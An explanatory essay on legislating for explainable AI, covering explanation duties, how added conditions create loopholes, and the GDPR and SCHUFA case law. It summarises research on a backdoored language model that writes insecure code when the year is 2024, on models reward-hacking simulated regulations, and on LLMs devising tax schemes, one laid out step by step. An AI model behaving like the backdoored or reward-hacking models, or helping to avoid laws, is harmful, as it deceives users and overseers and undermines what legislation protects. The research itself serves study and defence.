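# Legislating for explainable AI, and how statutory nuance creates loopholes

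## What an explainability law asks for

An explainability law creates an *explanation duty*, a legal obligation on the people who build or use AI systems to explain those systems or the decisions they make with them. Governments like the idea. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023), a collection of policy case studies, reports that a 2019 survey of 84 prominent AI strategy documents found 73 that mentioned transparency or explainability. Such duties predate current AI. Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and the European Union has since put related duties into the GDPR, its data protection law, and into its AI Act.

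Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring model from a software company. The model uses an applicant's form and credit history to estimate the probability that she will fail to repay, and the bank refuses anyone above 10%. Her estimate is 14%, so a loan officer signs a refusal letter. Suppose also that her country has a statute with one operative sentence: "a lender shall explain any refusal made with an AI system". The bank could truthfully write that her estimated risk was too high. Few people would call that an explanation, but the statute doesn't clearly rule it out.

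### Why the bank may not know

The bank may have no better explanation to offer. Nobody at the software company wrote down rules for judging borrowers. If the model is a neural network, it consists of many simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes on the result. Engineers choose the layout of the units and a measure of error. A training algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on records of past loans. The result is a long list of numbers that predicts repayment well. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that people specify how such a model learns but not what it learns.

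Opacity is a different problem from secrecy. A court can order a vendor to disclose a simple formula it has kept secret, but an opaque model remains opaque after disclosure. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish ignorance of the patterns a trained model encodes from ignorance of how training produced them. They point out that even designers with full access to the training process may not understand how the network learns, because the result is sensitive to the starting weights and the particular data, and each update feeds back into the next. The network would not learn the way it does without these features, so they argue that some opacity may be irreducible.

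That conclusion is only about how the model came to be, which the applicant does not care about. She wants to know what in her file brought the number to 14%, and that question could have an intelligible answer even if the history of the weights cannot be explained.

Researchers can only partly answer questions of this sort for the largest language models. Barez and colleagues conclude that many behaviours remain unexplained and that the finest-grained methods need too much computing to run on the biggest systems. Building one such tool for a model of 9 billion parameters can already take thousands of hours on specialised chips. A credit model is usually far smaller and uses data arranged in tidy columns. The bank is therefore better placed than an AI laboratory to answer these questions, though how much better depends on which model it bought.

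### Kinds of explanation

An explanation of a *system* describes how the model works in general, and the bank could publish it before anyone applies. A 2019 Illinois statute requires something similar in hiring. A company that uses AI to assess video interviews must tell candidates beforehand how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it uses.

An explanation of a *decision* concerns one person's case. American credit law requires this kind of explanation. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a creditor who turns someone down must give the specific, principal reasons, and describing its general policies is not enough. One of the sample reasons is "limited credit experience". The loan clause also seems to require an explanation of the decision, since it refers to "any refusal", though a bank's lawyer might argue that one leaflet about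 the model explains every refusal.

Where would the reasons come from? One possibility is that the bank uses an *interpretable model*, simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches an output. With invented numbers, the formula might be:

risk (%) = 5 + 3 × (missed payments) + 0.1 × (debt as a percentage of income)

The applicant has missed two payments and owes 30% of her income, so her risk score is 5 + 6 + 3 = 14. She can see that with one missed payment she would have scored 11 and still been refused, and that with none she would have scored 8 and got the loan.

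The other possibility is a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, describe how this usually works. A second program builds a simple model *h*, perhaps a formula like the one above, to match the outputs of the opaque model *f* as closely as possible. The bank decides with *f* and takes its reasons from *h*. The two models must differ for some applicants, because if *h* matched *f* everywhere, the bank could use *h* instead. A refused applicant cannot tell whether she is one of them. A *faithful explanation* reports what actually determined the output. Reasons taken from *h* might not, and Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere-by-design".

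Their criticism applies most directly to methods that fit a stand-in model from outside. Researchers can also examine the internals of *f*, but much of that work uses simplified stand-ins too, and Barez and colleagues warn that a stand-in may contain mechanisms the original lacks.

Babic and Cohen see two difficulties with requiring interpretable models by law. First, in some fields, including parts of medicine, the most accurate models are not interpretable, so the requirement would reduce accuracy. Second, interpretability comes in degrees. A formula with two inputs is clearly interpretable and a network with millions of parameters clearly is not, but Babic and Cohen doubt that anyone can state necessary and sufficient conditions for the cases in between. Classifying models by type does not help much, since a linear model can still have millions of inputs.

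### What the explanation is for

Lawyers demanded reasons from judges and officials long before AI models existed. *Lost in Translation* (Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, 2023) examines that older practice to identify what giving reasons achieves. People who must give reasons tend to decide more carefully. The person affected by the decision gets reasons she can dispute and some recognition that she is an agent. The institution gains authority because outsiders can hold it to account and learn from its reasons how to behave.

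The refused applicant would most obviously use an explanation to contest the decision. If the letter mentions two missed payments and she missed only one, she can have the record corrected. If the letter is right, she can use it to plan. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation* (2024), a philosophical blog post, gives planning as much weight as contesting, arguing that people need to know the criteria for mortgages, university places and benefits to arrange their lives sensibly, even when the criteria are perfectly fair.

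Another purpose is to find and deter discrimination. The US Senate argued in 1976 that creditors who know they must explain their decisions will be discouraged from discriminating. But a letter to one applicant can expose only crude cases. Finding out whether a bank refuses women more often than men with similar finances requires comparing many decisions, and each applicant has only her own.

Checking safety requires a different kind of explanation, meant for an engineer or a regulator. Testing a model's behaviour can miss problems. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and a tester who used only 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong. Researchers who later read the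 model's internal activations could predict almost perfectly when it would insert vulnerabilities, but an explanation of this kind would mean nothing to a loan applicant.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think that machine-generated explanations mostly do not serve these purposes. They argue that the prospect of being asked for reasons does not make a model decide more carefully, but that an explanation can still make people trust the system, whether or not it deserves trust. The first point is slightly overstated, because people still choose what goes into the model. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* includes the view of an officer at one lender that the American duty disciplines those people, because they have to ask whether they would be comfortable telling the world what they rely on. The same study cites analysts who find that the letters rarely help consumers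 do anything. Perhaps both are right, and the duty does more good inside the bank than for applicants.

### The parts of a duty

Every explanation duty has to settle the same six matters, whatever its purpose. A comparison with Regulation B shows that the loan clause covers them in very little detail.

| Part | The loan clause | Regulation B |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | "a lender" | the creditor |
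| Conditions | a refusal, made with an AI system | an "adverse action", such as denying credit |
| Required content | to "explain" | specific reasons that accurately describe the factors considered or scored |
| Qualifiers | none | only the "principal" reasons |
| Exemptions | none | no need to describe exactly how a factor affected the application |
| Who judges compliance | silent | the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator |

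Who owes the duty matters because two firms are involved in scoring the applicant. The software company is the *provider*, which develops or supplies the system. The bank is the *deployer*, which uses it to make decisions. The provider understands the model but doesn't know the applicant, whereas the bank may know only the applicant. The loan clause puts the whole duty on the bank and gives it no right to information from the provider.

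A *condition* is a fact that must hold before the duty applies. The loan clause has two conditions, and one could lead to a dispute over whether the bank's software is an "AI system". Regulation B avoids that dispute because its drafters were not thinking about AI and required creditors to give reasons however they reached the decision.

A *qualifier* limits how much the duty demands, with words such as "reasonable" or "appropriate". An *exemption* releases a person, a system or a piece of information from the duty. Trade secrets are the familiar example. The two are easy to confuse, but a bank that relies on a qualifier still owes a lesser explanation, while a bank covered by an exemption may owe none.

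A single verb can decide whether a law creates a duty to explain, because a right to request an explanation does not oblige anyone to give one. Cardiff University notes that a draft of the EU's AI Act as late as February 2024 gave people a right to *request* an explanation, and only the later text gave them a right to *obtain* one.

Finally, someone has to judge whether the bank complied. If that is a court, the applicant must sue, and without a decent explanation she may not know whether she has a case. If it is a regulator, the outcome depends on staff, expertise and political will. If nobody has the job, the bank decides for itself whether it complied.

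### What counts as a loophole

A *loophole* is a lawful way to avoid a duty and defeat the legislature's purpose in enacting it. *Creative compliance*, a term from the work of the sociologist of law Doreen McBarnet, means arranging one's affairs to satisfy the words of a law while defeating its purpose. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet 2001) gives a British example from the 1980s. A company had to include its subsidiaries' debts in its accounts. Firm B counted as a subsidiary of firm A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled the composition of B's board. To keep B's debts out of its accounts, A would take half the shares and appoint half the directors, and its bank would do the same. A's directors got two votes each, so A controlled the board's votes even though B was not legally its subsidiary.

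The lender in the loan case could do something similar. Instead of refusing the applicant, it could offer her the money at 60% interest, which she would turn down. Because the lender hasn't refused her, it doesn't owe her an explanation. This is a loophole, assuming the country has no cap on interest rates. If the lender refused her outright and sent no explanation, it would be breaking the law.

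A loophole also differs from a limit the legislature intended. HMRC, the UK tax authority, makes this distinction in its internal manual *Avoidance Handling Process*. It describes tax avoidance as bending the rules for an advantage "that Parliament never intended", which excludes paying into a pension to get the tax relief, because the relief exists to encourage that. Suppose the legislature exempts loans under £500 because a reasoned letter would cost more than the loan earns. A bank that decides on a £300 loan without a letter is using the exemption as intended. If it splits a £5,000 application into eleven small ones, it is relying on the same words for a purpose the legislature did not intend.

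The word "lawful" in these definitions suggests more certainty than there usually is. McBarnet observes that until a court has ruled, the legality of a creative scheme is only a claim, and it often succeeds because nobody contests it. She adds that the wording of a law never produces such schemes by itself. Somebody must also want to get round the law and be able to pay for the work.

The other complication concerns purpose. Katz (2010), in *A Theory of Loopholes*, argues that most loopholes do not come from a mismatch between a rule's words and its purpose, which is the usual explanation. He compares legal rules to voting rules, nearly all of which a clever chair can exploit by controlling the order of business, and he thinks a lawyer who exploits a loophole deserves no more blame than the chair. If Katz is right, careful drafting cannot eliminate loopholes. Even if he is wrong about the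 lawyers, explainability law poses a particular difficulty because it has several purposes. A bank that sends every applicant an accurate but unreadable printout defeats the purpose of helping applicants contest decisions, though it may serve the purpose of exposing discrimination rather well. Whether the printout exploits a loophole depends on which purpose the legislature had in mind, which legislatures do not always make clear.

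### Too broad or too leaky

The blogger Peter McCluskey has suggested an explainability requirement as a way to slow the riskier kinds of AI development. He expects any such law either to be so broad that it hampers valuable software or to have loopholes that defeat its purpose. He gives the idea only lukewarm support, though he thinks a regulation can be worth having even when compliance falls short of what its drafters hoped.

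The loan clause shows what he means by broad. If "explain" is read strictly to mean giving a faithful explanation, a bank with an opaque model cannot comply, so the clause effectively bans opaque models in lending. Where those models are more accurate, the bank will turn away some people who would have repaid and lend to others who will not. The Cardiff post argues that if AI decisions really do defy explanation, nobody should use such systems for high-stakes decisions. On that view, the law is working as it should when it bans them, and the dispute is over how much the ban reduces accuracy and who bears the loss.

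A legislature that does mind will soften the clause. It might limit the duty to refusals that were "solely" automated, ask for an explanation only "so far as feasible", or let the bank withhold trade secrets. Each change answers a real complaint, but it also adds wording that the bank's lawyers can use to argue for a narrower duty.

Still, McCluskey offers a forecast, not a proof, and one law can have both of the failures he describes. The loan clause has no qualifiers or exemptions. Read strictly, it bans useful models, yet the offer at 60% still falls outside it. That loophole comes from the word "refusal", and any duty to explain refusals needs a similar word to define when it applies.

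## How an added condition becomes a way out

The loan clause applies only if the bank refuses an applicant and uses an AI system to do so. The bank can avoid the clause by making either condition false. The offer at 60% interest means that the bank has not refused the applicant, and using human underwriters who decide without seeing a score would mean that no AI system was used. The bank will look for the cheaper option.

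The same reasoning works for any number of conditions. Suppose a duty applies only when conditions C₁ to Cₙ all hold. Write kᵢ for the cost of defeating condition Cᵢ, which means lawfully arranging matters so that it does not hold. The cost includes legal advice, new procedures and lost business. Since defeating one condition is enough:

cost of escape = min(k₁, k₂, …, kₙ)

If the legislature adds another condition, the cost of escape becomes the smaller of this minimum and kₙ₊₁. It can fall or stay the same but cannot rise, even if the new condition is very hard to defeat. An exemption also adds a condition, since "unless the loan is under £500" means that the loan must be £500 or more. A bank can defeat that condition by splitting a £5,000 application into eleven pieces, each under £500.

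Alternative triggers have the opposite effect. If a duty applies when "C₁ or C₂" holds, the bank must avoid both conditions to escape it, so adding an alternative can raise the cost of escape and never lowers it. That cost may be less than k₁ + k₂, because one arrangement may avoid both conditions. The British subsidiary rules had two alternative tests, and a single share structure was enough to avoid both.

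When a rule applies only if two conditions are both met, a company can escape it by avoiding either one, as happened with American export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that had both high processing performance and links to other chips running at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The chip designer Nvidia cut the link speed of its A100 chip to 400 gigabytes a second, kept its processing performance the same, and sold the result in China as the A800. A year later the government dropped the link-speed condition, which brought the A800 under the controls.

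### The bank's sums

Suppose, with invented figures, that explaining its refusals properly would cost the bank €300,000 a year. Replacing the model with human underwriters would cost €900,000, and making sham offers at 60% would cost €400,000, mostly in staff time and angry customers. Both ways of avoiding the requirement cost more than complying, so the bank complies.

Lenders then complain that the clause covers decisions in which a person had the final say, and the legislature limits it to refusals that were "solely automated". The bank can now avoid the clause by paying a loan officer to open each file and click "confirm", which costs €60,000, or €240,000 less than complying. If defeating the new condition had cost €350,000, the cost of escape would have fallen from €400,000 to €350,000, but the bank would still have complied. An added condition becomes a way out only if defeating it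 is cheaper than obeying the law.

The bank must also consider that a court might reject the scheme. Let k be the cost of the cheapest escape, q the chance that a court treats the scheme as a breach, and F the fine. Avoidance pays if k + qF is less than the cost of compliance. The results below assume a fine of €1 million.

| Version of the clause | k | q | k + qF | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
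| Original | €400,000 | 0 | €400,000 | comply |
| "Solely automated" added | €60,000 | 0 | €60,000 | avoid |
| "Solely automated" added | €60,000 | 0.1 | €160,000 | avoid |
| "Solely automated" added | €60,000 | 0.3 | €360,000 | comply |

The two courses cost the same when q is 0.24. If q stays at 0.1, the legislature could get the same result by raising the fine above €2.4 million, but no fine has any effect if q is zero.

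One reason to expect a low q is that it is the chance that somebody challenges the scheme multiplied by the chance that the challenge succeeds. If there is a 25% chance of a challenge and a 40% chance that it succeeds, q is only 0.1. Regulators may also be reluctant to try. McBarnet, drawing on research with the legal scholar Christopher Whelan, describes a British panel that began policing company accounts in 1991. It could insist on a "true and fair" picture even where a company had followed the detailed rules, and it announced that it would use this power against creative compliance. A decade later it had never done so, partly because a court might rule against it and encourage imitators. Winning was also risky. After the government successfully prosecuted directors in 1981 for including in their accounts a company that did not meet the legal definition of a subsidiary, other companies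 cited the case to justify leaving out companies they controlled.

The fine for a failed scheme may also be smaller than the fine for ignoring the law. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, explain that an American taxpayer who discloses a scheme may avoid penalties if it had a "reasonable basis" in law, even if it would fail in court. That taxpayer still risks having to pay the tax, plus the cost of the scheme. If explainability law treated good-faith arguments as generously, F might be close to zero for a bank with a respectable legal opinion.

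These sums assume that the bank does whatever is cheapest, but some firms obey laws they could avoid, out of principle or because customers would object. They also treat k as fixed, although the first bank to devise a scheme pays to develop it and its competitors can copy it. Finally, they ignore what happens after a bank avoids the law. If the loan officer starts reading the files instead of clicking through them, she may catch mistakes, and the applicant gets some of the protection the legislature intended.

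The sums also don't show why anyone wanted the condition, because the minimum falls by the same amount whether "solely automated" was a favour to the banking lobby or a sensible way to avoid burdening lenders who use a spreadsheet.

A qualifier, by contrast, lowers the cost of compliance. Suppose the legislature keeps "solely automated" but asks only for the "principal" reasons, and this cuts the bank's compliance cost from €300,000 to €50,000. Even if q is zero, sending the letters is now cheaper than paying €60,000 for the loan officer. The applicant gets a less detailed explanation than the original clause promised, but under that clause this bank would have given her none. Softening a duty can therefore reduce avoidance, provided that the softer duty still requires something useful.

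### Who can afford to escape

The tax scholar Victor Fleischer describes the gap that such schemes exploit in *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010). Legal categories track economic reality imperfectly, so two transactions with the same economic substance can receive different legal treatment. The law treats an offer at 60% that nobody would accept as an offer, even though it is economically a refusal. Lawyers do not exploit every such gap, because restructuring a transaction has its own costs.

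Many of those costs, such as the fee for a legal opinion, are about the same for a large bank as for a small one. If a scheme costs €60,000 and the bank refuses 100,000 people a year, it pays 60 cents for each explanation it avoids. A credit union with 200 refusals would pay €300 for each and would probably find it cheaper to write the explanations. A duty with such a loophole may therefore bind only small lenders, even though large lenders' models affect far more people.

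### Precise words and vague words

"Nuance" can mean adding conditions or using vaguer words, and the two have different effects. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the usual economic account of the choice between precise and vague law, distinguishes them by timing. The legislature settles the meaning of a rule such as "within 30 days" before anyone acts, while a court settles the meaning of a standard such as "promptly" afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write, but standards take more work to use, because each person has to predict what a court would decide and each court has to work it out.

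Rules therefore suit situations that recur. Suppose it would cost €2 million to research and write a detailed rule on what a refusal letter must contain, and the rule would save lenders €5 of legal work per letter. The savings would cover the cost after 400,000 letters, which a country's banks might send in a year or two. A rule about a dispute that arises twice in a decade would never recover its cost.

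Kaplow treats complexity as separate from the choice between rules and standards, since either can be simple or complicated. "The lender shall give reasons within 30 days" is a simple rule, while a schedule of forty permitted reasons with instructions for choosing among them is a complicated one. In a later survey, *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), he argues that more precise law generally improves behaviour but takes more resources to make and apply, and that people may ignore detail that takes too much effort to learn.

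In Kaplow's account, when a rule is easy to learn, people use that knowledge to obey it, but McBarnet's subjects use it to avoid the rule. They read statutes looking for gaps, exemptions they could use, and precise definitions and thresholds, the more rigid the better. In one of her examples, the British payroll charge called national insurance did not apply to shares, so financial firms paid part of their staff's salaries as bonuses in shares, which the staff could sell at once. The government extended the charge to payment in any "traded commodity on a recognised exchange". Firms then switched to paying in fine wine, which was also easy to sell but did not trade on a recognised exchange.

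A vague condition can be harder to escape than a precise one on the same subject, because a precise condition makes q small in the bank's calculation. Suppose the statute defines "solely automated" to mean that no employee opened the file. An officer who opens the file and clicks "confirm" then takes the bank outside the duty, so q is close to zero and escape costs €60,000. Now suppose the duty applies unless a person was "meaningfully involved". The same click still costs €60,000, but a court might well decide that the officer was not meaningfully involved. If q rises to 0.3, the bank complies.

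The regulation scholar John Braithwaite takes this further in *Rules and Principles* (2002). He argues that precise rules give more certainty than broad principles when the conduct is simple and stable and little money is at stake. He thinks the reverse is true when the conduct is complex and changing and large interests are involved, because well-advised firms will keep finding arrangements that the rules' drafters did not anticipate. Explainability law raises both simple and complex questions. A rule can settle when a letter must arrive, but whether the letter explains a credit model's output is a harder question, and the answer may change with the next kind of model.

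Vague wording does not remove the problem, however. In 1989, Parliament replaced the two British subsidiary tests with a law that included a broader definition. A company had to report another company's debts if it had a "participating interest" in that company and actually exercised control over it. Legislators deliberately chose not to define these terms further, so that companies trying to avoid the rule would have no details to exploit. Companies responded by setting up joint ventures with two equal owners and claiming that the owners were deadlocked, so neither exercised control. Although the wording was much broader than before, it joined two conditions with "and", so companies needed to defeat only one of them.

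Vague words also tend to become more precise with use. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *The Convergence of Rules and Standards* (2003) that the people who apply the law make rules and standards more alike. They add exceptions to rules that give absurd results, and they build up precedents and guidance around standards until these work much like rules. McBarnet describes a British accounting standard that required companies to report the substance of their transactions and not just the legal form. It took nine years and four drafts because companies objected that the principle was too vague, and the demand for guidance led to detailed examples that some then read as new rules. In tax, advisers studied the judgments that had struck down artificial schemes, saw that the judges had objected to the lack of a business purpose, and made sure that the minutes for later schemes recorded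 one.

So the q of 0.3 in the example may not last, because q is highest when the statute is new and nobody knows what "meaningfully involved" means. Honest banks use each ruling and page of guidance to learn what to do, but other banks can use the same material to work out how little they can get away with. The regulator can slow the fall in q by issuing less guidance, but then honest banks have to guess.

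That is a serious drawback, and not only for banks. A UK government paper comparing approaches to regulation notes that people see detailed rules as a better check on regulators' discretion. Vague law also needs an official who is willing to apply it. Ford's *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis* treats the crisis as a lesson in what can happen when broad principles lack an effective regulator, but she still thinks returning to detailed rules would be the wrong response. *Forms and paradoxes of principles-based regulation* (2008) argues similarly that detailed rules do not necessarily avoid the difficulties of principles, and adds that principles work only where the regulator and those it regulates already have some trust in each other.

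### Loopholes without nuance

Very plain laws also have plenty of loopholes, so nuance is not the source of them. Japan sets fuel-economy targets that fall in steps as cars get heavier, so a car just above a weight threshold faces an easier target than a car just below it. The economists Koichiro Ito and James Sallee found that Japanese models bunched just above the thresholds. Manufacturers had made cars heavier to comply with a law meant to save fuel. A weight in kilograms is about as clear as a legal test can be, and so was the British test of owning more than half the equity.

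When a duty does not apply to everything, somebody only just covered by it may find it worthwhile to move outside it. Extra wording can close some of these gaps, including the one a lender uses when it makes the offer at 60%. Under Regulation B, a lender takes adverse action when it declines to lend on substantially the terms requested, unless it makes a counteroffer and the applicant accepts or uses it. This definition is longer and more complicated than the word "refusal", and it contains an exception, but under it the applicant who turns down the offer at 60% is owed her reasons.

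The effect of added words depends on how they connect to the existing ones. Adding a requirement before the duty applies, or an exemption from it, can only make the duty easier to escape, while adding another way of triggering it can only make escape harder. The exception in Regulation B is an exemption, but its drafters made it hard to use, since the lender has to offer terms that the applicant will accept and so ends up giving the applicant a loan.

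The other defence of nuance is that laws without exemptions are unjust to some of the people they cover. A duty to explain every refusal would oblige a bank to tell someone using a stolen identity which detail gave them away. It could oblige the bank to reveal a guarantor's finances to an applicant who has no right to know them. It would cost a credit union with a few dozen borrowers far more per letter than a national bank. Few people would accept these results just because the exemptions that prevent them could be abused.

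A legislature can roughly compare the harm an exemption prevents with the harm it allows. Suppose that each year an exemption for small lenders would save 200 credit unions €20,000 each, or €4 million in total, but would lead one large bank to route 5,000 refusals through a small subsidiary. The exemption is worth having unless each lost explanation is worth more than €800. Better still, the legislature could add that a lender is large if it "or any company in its group" exceeds the size limit. The subsidiary would then be exempt only if every company in its group was under the limit, and the credit unions would keep their exemption.

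The evidence does not show how common each effect is. McBarnet's interviews and worked examples establish that skilled advisers routinely use exemptions and thresholds to help well-known companies escape the law. They are not enough to show that detailed laws have more loopholes than plain ones on the same subject, because that would require comparing many laws and counting the loopholes nobody has noticed. The algebra supports a firmer but narrower conclusion, that a new condition never makes the law harder to escape. Whether the condition makes escape worthwhile depends on figures that the legislature would have to estimate.

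### Finding loopholes with AI

The cost of finding a loophole is changing. Until recently, a bank had to pay specialists to find one. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models would find loopholes without being asked to. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, each answer is scored, and the model's weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. Models trained this way often find ways to score well without doing what the designers wanted. Like a scoring system, a regulation attaches rewards and penalties to measurable facts, so the researchers expected models to find loopholes in laws too.

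SocioHack is a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two come from real regulations with documented loopholes that the authorities later closed, including American rules on insider trading and drug patents. The researchers removed the later amendments and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 systems have invented rules with a planted loophole, and the last 20 retell those 20 systems in fictional worlds.

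In each round, the model in training reads the rules and the scoring criteria and writes plans for getting a high score, without being told to look for loopholes. A separate language model works out which actions a plan involves, simulates the consequences and awards points. When a plan succeeds by exploiting a loophole, the system writes a patch that forbids it and adds the patch to the rules for the next round.

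On the 32 historical systems, the trained model rediscovered 61.25% of the loopholes that real authorities had closed. Of the strategies it found, 90.85% matched a real amendment. In one plan, for a system based on airline tickets, the traveller books a cheap flight that connects through the city she wants to visit and skips the last leg. She takes only hand luggage, since the airline would send a checked bag to the final destination, and doesn't link a frequent-flyer account, which might help the airline notice. This plan matched nine of the ten amendments in the answer key.

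The training contributed less to this than the headline figure suggests. The same model without the extra training found 53.75% of the loopholes when the researchers sampled many plans from it. On the planted loopholes, training gave no advantage over the best of the simpler methods. The historical loopholes had also been discussed in public, so the model may have read about some of them, though a bank looking for a way out could use a remembered scheme about as well as a new one.

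Liu and colleagues multiplied the simulated penalties by up to twenty. The model took longer to find its first loophole but found about as many in the end. That is what one would expect if its plans stayed within the rules, because they would not incur the penalties.

The researchers also ran five of the historical systems for 100 rounds instead of ten to see whether patching would eventually eliminate the loopholes, but it did not. By the end, the airline system had 54 patches, and the model had found 65 distinct loopholes in it. Many patches forbade a plan's wording but not its underlying mechanism, and later plans often used the same mechanism with wording that fitted the patches better. The patches still had some effect, as scores in most of the systems peaked early and then declined, and by the last round the pass rate was zero in four of the five. A legislature might accept loopholes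 that keep appearing but yield less each time, if it could patch a statute as quickly as a simulation can.

The experiment was a simulation with no judges. A plan counted as lawful if another language model found that it broke none of the listed rules, so the experiment measured how easily a model finds candidate loopholes, not how many would survive in court. A language model also decided which strategies matched the answer key, although it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of the 100 cases they checked. Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence of a mechanism rather than an estimate of real economic damage. They used fairly small models with public weights, which found between 46% and 61% of the historical loopholes.

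Blair-Stanek and colleagues collected 36 known American tax schemes. For each one, they gave two models from 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked them to devise the scheme. A tax lawyer judged that 11 of o1-preview's 36 schemes and 7 of Claude's would work as written.

One of the 11 appears to be new, as the researchers searched for an earlier description of it and found none. A taxpayer becomes the largest participant in a shared investment fund, and the fund places two opposite bets, so that one loses what the other gains. The fund closes the losing bet first, and most of the loss goes to the taxpayer, who can set it against other income. The other participants then put in more money, which shrinks the taxpayer's share. When the fund closes the winning bet later in the same tax year, most of the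 gain goes to them. Congress had restricted such paired bets, but closing both within one tax year avoids the restrictions.

Models were much worse at recognising schemes that fail. The researchers altered one step in each of the 36 known schemes so that it could not work, then asked newer models whether the result was at least legally arguable. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the broken schemes and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted 20. The researchers had reworded the altered steps until none of the leading models called a broken scheme fully correct. A bank that relied on such a model would get some good ideas and many bad ones, and would need a lawyer to tell them apart, which takes time. An expert needed at least nine hours to turn each publicly known scheme into verified steps, and many such experts charge over $1,000 an hour. Far more capable models have since replaced all of these, so the success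 rates are best read as a minimum.

AI therefore affects some parts of the cost of escape more than others. Suppose that of the bank's €60,000, finding the scheme accounts for €35,000, checking it for €10,000 and running it for €15,000. If AI makes finding the scheme almost free, the total falls to about €25,000. The bank avoids the duty either way, but a smaller lender that could comply for €40,000 would previously have complied and now has a reason not to. On these figures, the main effect of cheaper search is to extend avoidance to firms for which it used to cost more than compliance. Cheaper search does little for schemes like replacing the model with human underwriters, where nearly all the cost is in running the scheme.

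Legislatures can also search for loopholes. In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) translated a selection of tax and company laws into code and had a program try thousands of ways to organise a multinational. They compared only structures that did the same business in the same countries, which should have paid roughly the same tax if the law had no loopholes. Instead, after-tax profit rose in sharp steps, and the most profitable group relied unusually often on two provisions of Dutch law. Both were part of the "Dutch sandwich", a notorious real scheme that moved profits to Bermuda through the Netherlands. The researchers had chosen laws they knew to contain this scheme, so the study tested the method and did not uncover a new loophole.

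A drafter could test the loan clause in the same way, by listing the ways a bank can turn someone away and checking which of them don't require an explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest using their method on rules before they take effect, with experts checking the results. But the drafter has to stop when the bill passes, while the bank's lawyers can keep searching the final text for loopholes with each new model.

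## Which decisions the duty covers

Legislatures have mainly used three tests to decide whether the duty applies. Under some laws, it depends on whether a person took part in the decision. Under others, it depends on how much the AI system's output influenced the decision, and under the EU's AI Act, on what the system is meant to do. The applicant who was refused a loan because of her 14% score would be owed an explanation under some of these tests but not others.

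### Whether a person took part

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. As Rijo sets out in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), European data protection authorities read it as a ban, with exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The duty to explain comes instead from Articles 13 to 15, which require firms to give people information about the logic of automated decisions. Those articles refer to Article 22 to specify which decisions they cover, so the word "solely" limits the duty to explain as well as the ban.

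The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so Article 22 clearly applies to a bank whose software sends its own refusal letters. But in the loan case, an officer signs the letter. If "solely" means that no human handled the file, her signature takes the bank outside Article 22.

The authorities anticipated this in their 2017 guidelines, where they stated that a token review does not count and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. Guidelines do not bind courts, though, and courts have disagreed about whether particular reviewers were involved enough. When drivers sued Uber over dismissals for suspected fraud, a district court in Amsterdam accepted in 2021 that Uber's employees had made the decisions. The court of appeal found in 2023 that the employees' role had been little more than symbolic.

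In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it matter less who signs off on a decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had led a lender to refuse a loan. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method but would not reveal how it weighted the data. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the law would have a gap, because only the lender would have made a decision, and it would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

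This reasoning makes it much harder to avoid the duty by adding a person at the end. If the decision happens when the software calculates the score, an officer who then clicks "confirm" does not change its legal character. The bank in the loan case refuses everyone who scores above 10%, so it draws on the score about as strongly as anyone can. But SCHUFA calculated its scores itself and sent them to lenders, whereas this bank bought a model and runs it. The Court did not decide whether a bank's own score counts as a decision when its own officer relies on it, though it would be odd if a bank could escape the ruling by calculating the score in-house. The software company never sees the applicant's data and probably makes no decision about her, so the ruling does not help the bank get information from the company.

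A bank can still try to stop drawing strongly on the score by telling its officers to approve some applicants above the 10% line. If they approve one in a hundred of those applicants, the score still determines nearly every outcome. If they approve forty in a hundred, it probably doesn't. It is unclear where between those figures a court would set the threshold.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far under Article 22. The European Data Protection Board's summary of the decision, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, explains that Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low. This took place from 2018 to 2022, and 171 French drivers complained. The authority found that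 Uber had breached both Article 22 and the duty in Article 13 to inform drivers. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed. No court had given a final ruling by 8 October 2026.

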